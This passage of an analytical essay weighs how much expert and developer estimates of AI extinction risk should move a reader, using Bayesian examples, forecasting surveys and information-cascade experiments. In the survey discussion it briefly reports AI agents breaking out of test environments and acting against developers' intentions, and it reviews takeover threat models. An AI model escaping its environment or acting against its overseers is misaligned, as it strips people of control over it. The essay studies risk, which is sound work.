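Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies' claims, dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and rejects the idea that Coxon was an entry-level employee. He accepts that Coxon, after about three years inside the two companies, can testify to what people there are thinking. Coxon says they "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is good evidence against deliberate exaggeration,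 but it does little to rule out Ball's other suggestion, because people who had absorbed a myth would be just as earnest.

### From capability claims to risk estimates

The mathematicians confirmed that AI had become very good at mathematics, but they did not vouch for Hubinger as a careful judge of risk. By Kovalenko's account, they also argued that it would be wrong to dismiss the warnings as exaggeration. This suggests an argument that sceptics who distrust the companies for overstating what their systems can do should trust the companies' researchers more about danger, because the mathematicians found that the systems can do what was claimed.

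The argument has some force against critics whose case relied on AI's abilities being exaggerated. The mathematicians who issued the Leiden Declaration in June, for example, complained of a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what AI products can do (quoted in Tangermann, *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*). Bender's phrase about unsubstantiated claims of power also predates most of the summer's results. By September, specialists had substantiated several of those claims, at least in mathematics.

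But a source can be accurate about abilities and unreliable about risk. An engineer may know exactly how fast a car can go and have no idea how many people will die in accidents. Suppose the reader thinks the developer could be any of these:

- a sound judge of both abilities and risk, with probability 0.5;
- a promoter who is unreliable about both, with probability 0.3;
- an enthusiast who describes abilities accurately but is unreliable about risk, with probability 0.2.

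Claims about abilities survive an outside check nine times in ten if they come from a sound judge or an enthusiast, but only three times in ten if they come from a promoter. When the mathematicians confirm the claims, the probability of a sound judge rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.09 + 0.18) = 0.625. The reader's estimate after the warning is then 36 per cent, compared with 31 per cent without the check and 45 per cent with testimony about the developer's judgement of risk. Even a check that ruled out the promoter entirely would raise the estimate only to 40 per cent.

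The improvement depends on what the reader already suspected. If the reader gives the promoter a probability of only 0.05 and the enthusiast 0.45, the same check raises trust from 0.5 to about 0.52 and the final credence from 31 to 32 per cent. Ball is closer to this second reader, since he suspects people who are captivated by their own inventions. On his assumptions, he would be right to consider a correct proof of a famous theorem a poor reason to trust an AI researcher's views on the end of the world.

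To raise a reader's trust to 0.8, an outsider would need to know how the developer reasons about danger, perhaps from having seen earlier warnings tested. A few of the signatories may know this about particular researchers, but their lack of significant involvement with AI companies makes it less likely.

### What mathematicians stand to lose

Having no financial interest in AI companies doesn't make someone neutral about AI. Mathematicians' prestige has rested largely on solving problems that nobody else could solve, and AI systems had just begun to solve such problems. Luckhurst headlined her report on the profession's mood "Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?", meaning a threat to the subject. The Fields medallists had expressed the same worry in their declaration a few days before the letter.

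This stake strengthens one part of the letter as evidence and weakens another. Mathematicians who admit that machines can now do some of their best work are speaking against their own interest. They would presumably have preferred to report that the results were trivial, so their testimony about AI's progress is more credible than a disinterested person's. But the same stake gives them a reason to want AI development slowed even if they don't expect it to kill anyone, so their alarm about its implications is less informative.

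Suppose, for illustration, that mathematicians worried only about extinction would write a letter with probability 0.6 if the target claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Mathematicians who feared for their profession would write it with probability 0.6 either way. A reader who thinks the two motives equally likely should use 0.6 and 0.45, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33 instead of 2. The letter then raises the reader's probability for the claim from 20 to 25 per cent, rather than to 33. The possible professional motive is an undercutting defeater of the same kind that critics use against the companies, and anyone who applies it to Anthropic's staff should be willing to apply it to Oxford's.

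Motives are hard to guess from a person's position. Gowers remarks that people may consider him "pro-AI" because he runs a group in Cambridge on automatic theorem proving. His group hoped to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it, but language models have succeeded without any such insight, which he sees as more of a reason for him to be against AI. Timothy Nguyen, who predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well", works for Google DeepMind and so has an interest in favor of AI. In a reply published beside Nguyen's by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, pointed out that mathematicians themselves built a system that rewards people for producing more and more papers, and he thought it strange for them to blame machines for becoming efficient at it.

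The financial separation between mathematicians and AI companies may also be temporary. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the programme, OpenAI has pledged $5 million, and some of the funding will go to mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. The announcement came a month after the letter and cannot have influenced it. But it may become harder to find 42 eminent mathematicians who can make the same declaration, particularly among those who know AI-generated mathematics best. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration suggests using expert advice to assess claims about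 AI systems. Governments that follow this suggestion will need to find out who pays the experts.

### Tsimerman's change of career

A sceptic who discounts what experts say might give more weight to what they give up. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 for work that included helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, and announced at the press conference that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. Rieger (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thought the best place to work on it was inside an AI company. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reports that the decision brought him harsh criticism.

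The institute he set up in September is not affiliated with any larger institution or company, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. He will be its scientific director. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. He said the institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else made superintelligence safe before the institute opened.

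Few people would turn away from research at the height of their reputation to promote a danger they didn't believe in. Suppose a mathematician in Tsimerman's position would turn from research to warning about AI with probability 0.04 if sincerely worried and 0.002 if not. The change is then 20 times as likely if he is sincere, so a reader who began with even odds on his sincerity should become about 95 per cent sure of it.

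However, the sacrifice is smaller than it first appears. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman is taking leave from the University of Toronto, so he can presumably go back. He had already stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he was unsure about the future of mathematics. Gowers says one of Tsimerman's two reasons for the change was that he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed, and leaving a field is a smaller sacrifice if you expect it to decline. Tsimerman also had no bigger prize in mathematics left to win.

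None of this gives much reason to doubt his sincerity. He had co-written a paper on the ways AI might kill everyone a year before he won the medal, when he had no new job to justify. But his sincerity shows only that he believes what he says. Suppose, again for illustration, that a sincere mathematician would come to believe in a serious danger and say so with probability 0.3 if the target claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, while an insincere one would say the same with probability 0.25 either way. With even odds on his sincerity, Tsimerman's warning moves a reader from 20 to about 23 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence or complete certainty that he is sincere, it moves them to about 27, because a sincere person's beliefs are informative only to the extent that they depend on what is true.

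Changing careers over a risk may be weak evidence that the risk is real, since people tend to check their reasoning before they rearrange their lives around it. Tsimerman had watched AI with growing concern for a decade, so his move was probably not a sudden enthusiasm. But he now directs an institute whose purpose depends on the danger being real, which gives him a stake of his own and would make it harder to admit he was wrong. His reasons for worrying before he changed careers are therefore better evidence than his continued worry afterwards.

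## What the original estimates rest on and whether they are independent of each other

However careful the mathematicians were, they endorsed a guess, so the value of their endorsement also depends on how the developers arrived at it. If Hubinger and researchers at other companies each reached a figure of about 10 per cent from separate evidence, their agreement would be impressive. But if they all took it from the same few books and conversations, the mathematicians were supporting something close to a single opinion.

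### How people arrive at a figure

Most people who estimate the probability of extinction use their overall judgement. They read the arguments, watch what AI systems can do and choose a figure that matches how worried they feel. Such judgements can contain real knowledge, just as an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. But the nurse usually learns within a day or so whether the feeling was right, and nobody has had such feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

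Some people break the problem into steps instead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, much like the five in the argument from mathematics:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

This method lets readers see which step they dispute, but modest disagreements about the steps multiply into a large one about the total. A slightly more worried reader might choose 0.8, 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, for a total of about 20 per cent, while a slightly less worried one might choose 0.5, 0.7, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.95, for about 1 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10 per cent. The reviewers of his report, who had all read the same argument, gave totals from 0.00002 per cent to more than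 77 per cent.

Surveys reach far more people, but respondents often answer quickly, and some would never have come up with a number unless asked. Their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### What the developers have said about their reasons

Hubinger's figure appears to be an overall judgement. In the part of his post quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he gives it as a personal view, without a calculation. He did give some reasons. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself until it threatened humanity. He did not explain how it would then kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

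This outlines an argument without giving probabilities for its parts. A reader cannot tell whether Hubinger thinks self-improvement is nearly certain and usually survivable, or fairly unlikely and usually fatal. Both views could lead to the same total, but evidence about the speed of AI progress would change them by very different amounts.

Much of the estimate seems to depend on self-improvement, where an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers this plausible given what current systems can do, and reports that AI companies are starting to pursue it. But he argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's growing share of research work as proof that the process has begun, because each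 round of improvements must add to the capacity for the next. An AI that doubled the speed of a laboratory's programming once, and then had no further effect, would be very useful but would not start the process.

Other developers share Hubinger's premise. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement shows that Hubinger's main worry was common in the industry two months before he gave his number. It does not show that the signatories agree with the number, because it gives no probability and does not mention extinction.

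Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda had also reviewed Carlsmith's report, as had Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book that Gowers read. A reviewer can still form his own view, but these people were already familiar with one another's work.

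### Surveys from 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might hold this policy preference because of extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, or because even a 1 per cent risk of extinction seems intolerable, so the result gives little support to any particular probability of extinction.

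The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel produces probabilities by regularly questioning AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

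| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the scenarios differ roughly fivefold. This fits the later dates, but for 2030 they differ more than twelvefold.

Extinction would count as a catastrophe under the definition, so a consistent forecaster cannot think extinction more likely than catastrophe. These answers therefore imply that the median expert's probability of extinction by 2050 is at most 5 per cent, even if progress is rapid. Hubinger gave a figure at least twice as high for a date 14 years earlier. He may know things that the panel did not, but his estimate is not the typical view of AI experts.

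The panel answered before the summer's largest mathematical results and before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environments, so its members might now give higher figures. Fast progress in mathematics should mostly persuade them that the rapid scenario is the right one, and they had already said what they expected in that case. The breakouts are more likely to have changed those expectations, because they are evidence about whether people can control the systems.

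The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether such events would lead governments to act before anything much worse happened. A person can therefore expect serious accidents and still think extinction unlikely, because the accidents may prompt governments to prevent it.

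The same experts can look more or less worried depending on what a survey asks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 per cent named existential risk in response to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team sorted the replies by hand and treated them as evidence of researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance and mass disinformation a 90 per cent chance could easily name disinformation, so the share of researchers who named existential risk doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

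The researchers also answered long before the study appeared. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the survey ran in the summer of 2024, when models that reason at length before answering were not yet available. At that time, 54 per cent of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9 per cent thought the reverse.

People outside the AI companies can be worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expect something like human-level general AI within a few years, and that a sizeable minority fear humans will lose control of it. These respondents do not owe their careers to AI, but they presumably learned much of what they know about it from the companies and the press, so their concern may come from the same sources as everyone else's.

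### How wording moves the answer

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016 under Katja Grace. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier rounds.

Grace and her colleagues asked some of their respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The second group was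 probably no more pessimistic than the first, and naming a particular cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

The same survey contains an even larger inconsistency about dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer together.

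Ordinary people's answers can move much further. After a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. In the usual percentage format, the median answer was 5 per cent. When respondents saw the odds of some rare events and gave their answers as "one in so many", the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The second format is not necessarily better, since a list of very rare events may push answers down. But when a change of format has such a large effect, few respondents can have had a definite probability in mind. Nobody appears to have run this comparison with AI developers, who have thought about the subject for longer.

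Critics have also objected to the AI Impacts questions. Half the respondents in 2023 put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints that asking the questions this way promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. It also reported AI Impacts' funding links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main dangers to humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions.

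Dietterich was one of about 20,000 researchers invited, of whom only around one in seven answered. Suppose half of those who answered would give 5 per cent or more, which is only about 7 per cent of everyone invited. The true share would be 7 per cent if every nonrespondent would have given a lower figure, and 93 per cent if every nonrespondent would have given 5 per cent or more. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is. Her survey is still good evidence that serious concern was not confined to a fringe by 2023, but it does not establish whether 5 or 10 per cent is the right figure for the risk.

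### Specialists and skilled forecasters

If experts disagree because they have not heard each other's reasons, discussion should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of them specialists in AI risk. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

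The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of that. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Even the specialists' figure is far below Hubinger's, although it covers the rest of the century. But the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute later checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had done poorly. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems did it in July 2025. The experts, who were more alarmed about long-term risk, came closer on this question, but across the tournament's short-term questions the institute found no clear relationship between a person's accuracy and their views on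 long-term risk.

The superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of progress. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the experts gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The superforecasters expected this by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They can therefore no longer be dismissed for failing to see how fast AI is moving.

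Some other people are calm about AI risk because they are unfamiliar with the main ideas in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about these ideas and the usual objections to them. The experts fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

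Field thinks that explaining these concepts better would help. That may be right for researchers who have never met the arguments, but unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the superforecasters in 2022 were not persuaded after months with people who knew the arguments very well. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could be why they know the concepts. In either case, a researcher who dismisses the danger without knowing the arguments provides little evidence that it is small, and some sceptics are reflectors too.

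### Where shared errors could come from

Field's result comes closest to measuring how shared reading affects opinions about AI risk, but it shows only an association. There is also plenty of circumstantial evidence. Almost everyone who works on the subject knows Bostrom's 2014 book and the work of Yudkowsky and Soares, and their standard arguments appear in most estimates. If these writers overlooked a reason why advanced AI would be easy to control, their readers could all put the risk too high. Sceptics also share sources, such as the long history of failed predictions about AI, and could all put the risk too low.

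The developers also know one another. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that he had heard fear from the same people who choose cautious words for the press. Zeteo had gathered warnings from nine experts by 10 September and attributed the rush to Coxon's resignation. The resignation explains why they all spoke in the same two days, but not why they believed what they said. Axios points out that influential figures such as Hinton had held similar views for years. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish "common knowledge". When experts know each other's opinions, it is harder to find one that the others have not influenced.

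Nobody has measured how closely the errors in developers' extinction estimates are correlated. Doing so would be very difficult, because an error is the difference between an estimate and the right answer, which is unknown. If the correlation were 0.5, the nine experts' estimates would provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Other guesses about the correlation could give any number from one to nine.

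There is better evidence that people inside a company share expectations about what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. The staff may be right, since they use the newest models every day and see some of them before release. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they work with colleagues who expect it too. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it included no question about extinction.

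Career choice could greatly weaken the evidence that safety researchers' views provide, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose that 40 per cent of all AI researchers would put the risk at 10 per cent or more if the target claim is true, and 20 per cent would do so if it is false. Learning that a randomly chosen researcher is this worried then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose that worried researchers join safety teams with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.01. If the claim is true, the share of safety researchers who are worried is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.006), or 87 per cent. If it is false, the share is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008), or 71 per cent. Learning that a randomly chosen safety researcher is worried therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because most safety researchers would be worried in either case.

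The size of this effect among AI developers is a guess, and some selection works in the opposite direction. The people most afraid of advanced AI may refuse to work for a company that builds it, and those who helped build it have a reason to believe it is safe. Safety researchers also learn things on the job that outsiders do not, which would make their opinions more informative than the example suggests.

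In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026) traces the industry's predictions to ideologies that pervade the technology world. She has seen this culture firsthand during years of building and researching AI, but her essay is one participant's opinion and does not measure how much these ideologies change anyone's estimate.

Hubinger said more than 10 per cent, Nanda said at least 10, and the survey medians are 1, 3, 5 and 10. People who are unsure of a probability tend to choose a round number, so "10 per cent" may mean anything from about 7 to 15. This matters especially for the target claim because its threshold is exactly 10. A developer whose considered view was 8 per cent might say 10 in public and seem to support the claim, even though 8 per cent contradicts it.

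Seeing a published figure can also shift people's own estimates towards it. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. If an obviously random number can have this effect, a respected colleague's estimate probably can too. Whether this affected Nanda or anyone else in September is conjecture, and a researcher who had settled on a figure years earlier would be less susceptible.

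Anonymity can reduce some of these pressures, because anonymous respondents have less need to please an employer or defend a reputation. An expert study of AI catastrophes removed names from the answers and reported them only in aggregate, which the University of Queensland (2026) notes limits how much individual interests can influence the results. Anonymity does not, however, remove the influence of the books that respondents have all read.

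### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

The most thorough case against using these figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that governments routinely use probabilities, but ask what would justify using one for AI extinction risk.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no comparable record for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters could look at species that humans have wiped out, or at earlier dangerous technologies, but the estimate would depend on the comparison, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid that has never struck the Earth because they have a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. No theory of that quality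 describes how an advanced AI would behave or how governments would respond. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason for a government to impose burdensome policies on people who do not share that judgement.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their extinction estimate is accurate, because the record mostly covers events that are neither very rare nor unprecedented. Small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 0.01 per cent chance. The probability that none of the events happens is 37 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 99 per cent if the second is. That outcome would therefore favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 2.7, although their estimates differ a hundredfold. Extinction estimates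 cannot be tested even 100 times.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile under a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Better cybersecurity, for example, is useful whether or not AI ever threatens human survival.

Their argument is two years older than the September warnings, and some of its premises have weakened since. In 2024 there was hardly any evidence of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions outside artificial tests. The incidents of 2026 have begun to provide a record of how often this happens and how quickly people notice, which an analyst could use to improve the estimate for one or two steps of the argument. But there is still no record or theory on which to base estimates for the last steps, from an escaped system to the death of every human being. Hubinger's figure includes all of these last steps, and they can change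 the total by a factor of ten or more.

The estimates also measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people mean different things by "doom", which may refer to humans using AI as a weapon, humans losing control of it, or both. Christiano spoke of losing control, the AI Impacts survey combined extinction with disempowerment, and the forecasting panel asked about the death of a tenth of humanity. Listing these figures side by side as estimates of one risk overstates both the agreement and the disagreement between them.

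### Why refusing to give a number does not avoid one

The usual reply is that governments have to act or not act, and that each choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities. A minister who says the risk is unknowable and therefore does nothing is acting as if it were low. Refusing to give a number only hides that assumption from people who might challenge it.

Suppose a safety measure costs C, would remove a fraction f of the extinction risk, and would be protecting something worth L. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the measure is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is greater than C / (f × L). Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, and valuing each life at $1 million, L is $8 quadrillion. If a measure costs $100 billion and removes a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive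 is acting as though the risk were lower than that. (These figures are again illustrative.)

This reply seems correct but limited, and it also shows that a decision may need only a rough estimate. Anyone whose probability is 1, 10 or 30 per cent should support the $100 billion measure if they accept the other figures. For a restriction on AI that would cost the world $50 trillion and remove the same tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 6.25 per cent. Support would then be justified at 10 per cent but not at 3 per cent, and the surveys suggest that nobody can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

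Narayanan and Kapoor could also answer that the calculation still depends on a guess about f, the share of the risk that a policy would remove. Nobody knows whether a given policy would remove a tenth of the risk, a hundredth of it, or none, and some policies might make it worse. Because L is so large, even a tiny probability combined with a hopeful guess about f can appear to justify almost any expense. A government that needs a number would do better to use a range, such as 0.1 to 20 per cent, and check whether its decision changes anywhere within it. This makes the assumption explicit without overstating what is known.

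### What an endorsement can inherit

Like the trusting colleague in the earlier example, a person who vouches for a developer can at most tell a reader that the developer is a sound judge. In the earlier model of trust, a warning from a developer known to be a sound judge had a likelihood ratio of 6, enough to raise a reader's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent. That ratio now looks too high, because informed people disagree widely and none of them has had much feedback.

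Suppose instead that a sound judge would give the warning with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. An unreliable developer would still give it with probability 0.5 either way. If the reader thinks the developer is equally likely to be sound or unreliable, the warning has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.40, or about 1.4, and raises their credence in the claim from 20 to 26 per cent. An endorsement that convinced the reader the developer was sound would raise it only to 33 per cent. An endorser with their own evidence for the claim, beyond the developer's, could raise it further.

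The limit applies to Hubinger's probability but not to his statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence. That statement concerns the present, and as head of the company's alignment science team he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether it is true. He also had good reason to wish it were false. Someone who has checked that he is honest could therefore repeat the statement with considerable confidence. His honesty supports the ">10%" estimate much less, because a completely honest person can be wrong about that number by a factor of ten and have no way of finding out.

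## How repeating an estimate can look like confirming it

Hubinger published his estimate once, in a reply to Coxon's resignation post. Within days it appeared under many headlines, sometimes with a different number or attributed to someone else. Each appearance could feel like another reason to believe it. Repetition can mislead people in several ways, sometimes even when no one is careless.

### How a cascade starts

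In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and set aside their own evidence, so later choices add no new information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that a cascade can start among rational people after only two decisions.

In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. Each also has a private piece of evidence, which has the same probability of being right for everyone, above one half. At the start, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong, and people adopt if they think it is more likely to be right.

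Suppose the behaviour is signing a letter about a danger, and that signing is right if the danger is real. Anna, Boris, Clara and David decide in that order, and each one's private evidence is right two times in three. Favourable evidence then doubles the odds that the danger is real, and unfavourable evidence halves them. (The names and numbers are illustrative.)

Anna has only her own evidence, so she signs if it is favourable. If she signs, Boris can infer that her evidence was favourable. If his is also favourable, the odds are 4 to 1 and he signs. If his is unfavourable, it cancels hers and he tosses a coin.

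Suppose Boris signs too. Clara cannot be sure what he saw, because he might have signed on a coin toss. He would sign with probability 5/6 if the danger is real and 2/3 if it isn't, so his signature multiplies the odds by only 5/4, from 2 to 2.5. If Clara's own evidence is unfavourable, it halves the odds to 1.25. That is still better than even, so she signs whatever her evidence is.

David can work out that Clara would have signed whatever her own evidence showed, so he learns nothing from her signature. He faces the same odds of 2.5 to 1 that she did and also signs regardless of his own evidence, which leaves the next person facing those odds too. A hundred signatures added this way would justify a credence of 71 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Anna's signature alone.

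Cascades in this model start quickly and are often wrong. Even if each person's evidence is barely better than chance, the probability that a cascade has begun after ten people is more than 99.9 per cent. By Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula, the group eventually settles on the wrong choice 29 per cent of the time if each person's evidence is right two times in three, and still 6 per cent of the time if it is right nine times in ten.

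Everyone in the queue reasons well, but they see only one another's choices, not one another's evidence. If each signatory published the evidence they had seen, unfavourable evidence would accumulate even while people kept signing, and once there was enough of it, they would stop. The economists also compare these two cases, and the comparison is a good reason to prefer a letter with a few signatories who each give reasons to one with many who give none.

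A cascade is also fragile, because so little evidence supports it. If someone published one piece of unfavourable evidence as strong as Clara's, David's odds would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and his conclusion would again depend on his own evidence.

The Royal Society letter only partly matches the model. The organisers published the 42 names together, so the model's queue describes the 500 later endorsers better than the original group. People in the model also see who refused, whereas a public list shows only who agreed. That difference would make a cascade in favour of signing more likely. But mathematicians talk to one another, and a colleague who explains her reasons shares her evidence as well as her decision. There is no evidence either way on whether a cascade happened, since the finished list would look the same in both cases.

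### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether real people behave like Clara. They used two urns, one with two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", the other with two marked "b" and one marked "a". They chose an urn at random without telling participants which. In turn, each participant privately drew a ball from it, looked at the ball, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it was. They paid participants for correct guesses.

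A single draw points to the correct urn two times in three, as in the letter example. If the first two people both guess the "a" urn, someone who then draws a "b" should still guess "a", assuming the others reported their draws honestly. Cascades of this kind formed in about seven in ten of the rounds where the early guesses made them rational.

In the other rounds, people with a contrary draw often announced it anyway. Doing so probably made them a little more likely to lose money, but it gave everyone behind them in the queue some information.

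Rewards affect how readily people repeat one another's judgments. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that paid people for agreeing with the group, to imitate settings where people benefit from reporting what others report. They observed substantial cascades. They also tried paying everyone when the majority was right, which gives people who report early a reason to reveal their own draw so that others can use it. Professional life probably often resembles the version that rewards conformity.

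### Whether readers notice a shared source

People in a cascade know that some choices are uninformative and allow for it. Newspaper readers may not.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave three groups of 80 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another read the same five articles, except that all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. The last group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article. Everyone rated their agreement that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

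Compared with readers who read one article on each side, those who saw four experts were 15 points more confident (0.74 standard deviations), and those who saw the same expert four times were 13 points more confident (0.61 standard deviations). Most people could identify afterwards which experts the articles had cited, so they had noticed the repetition.

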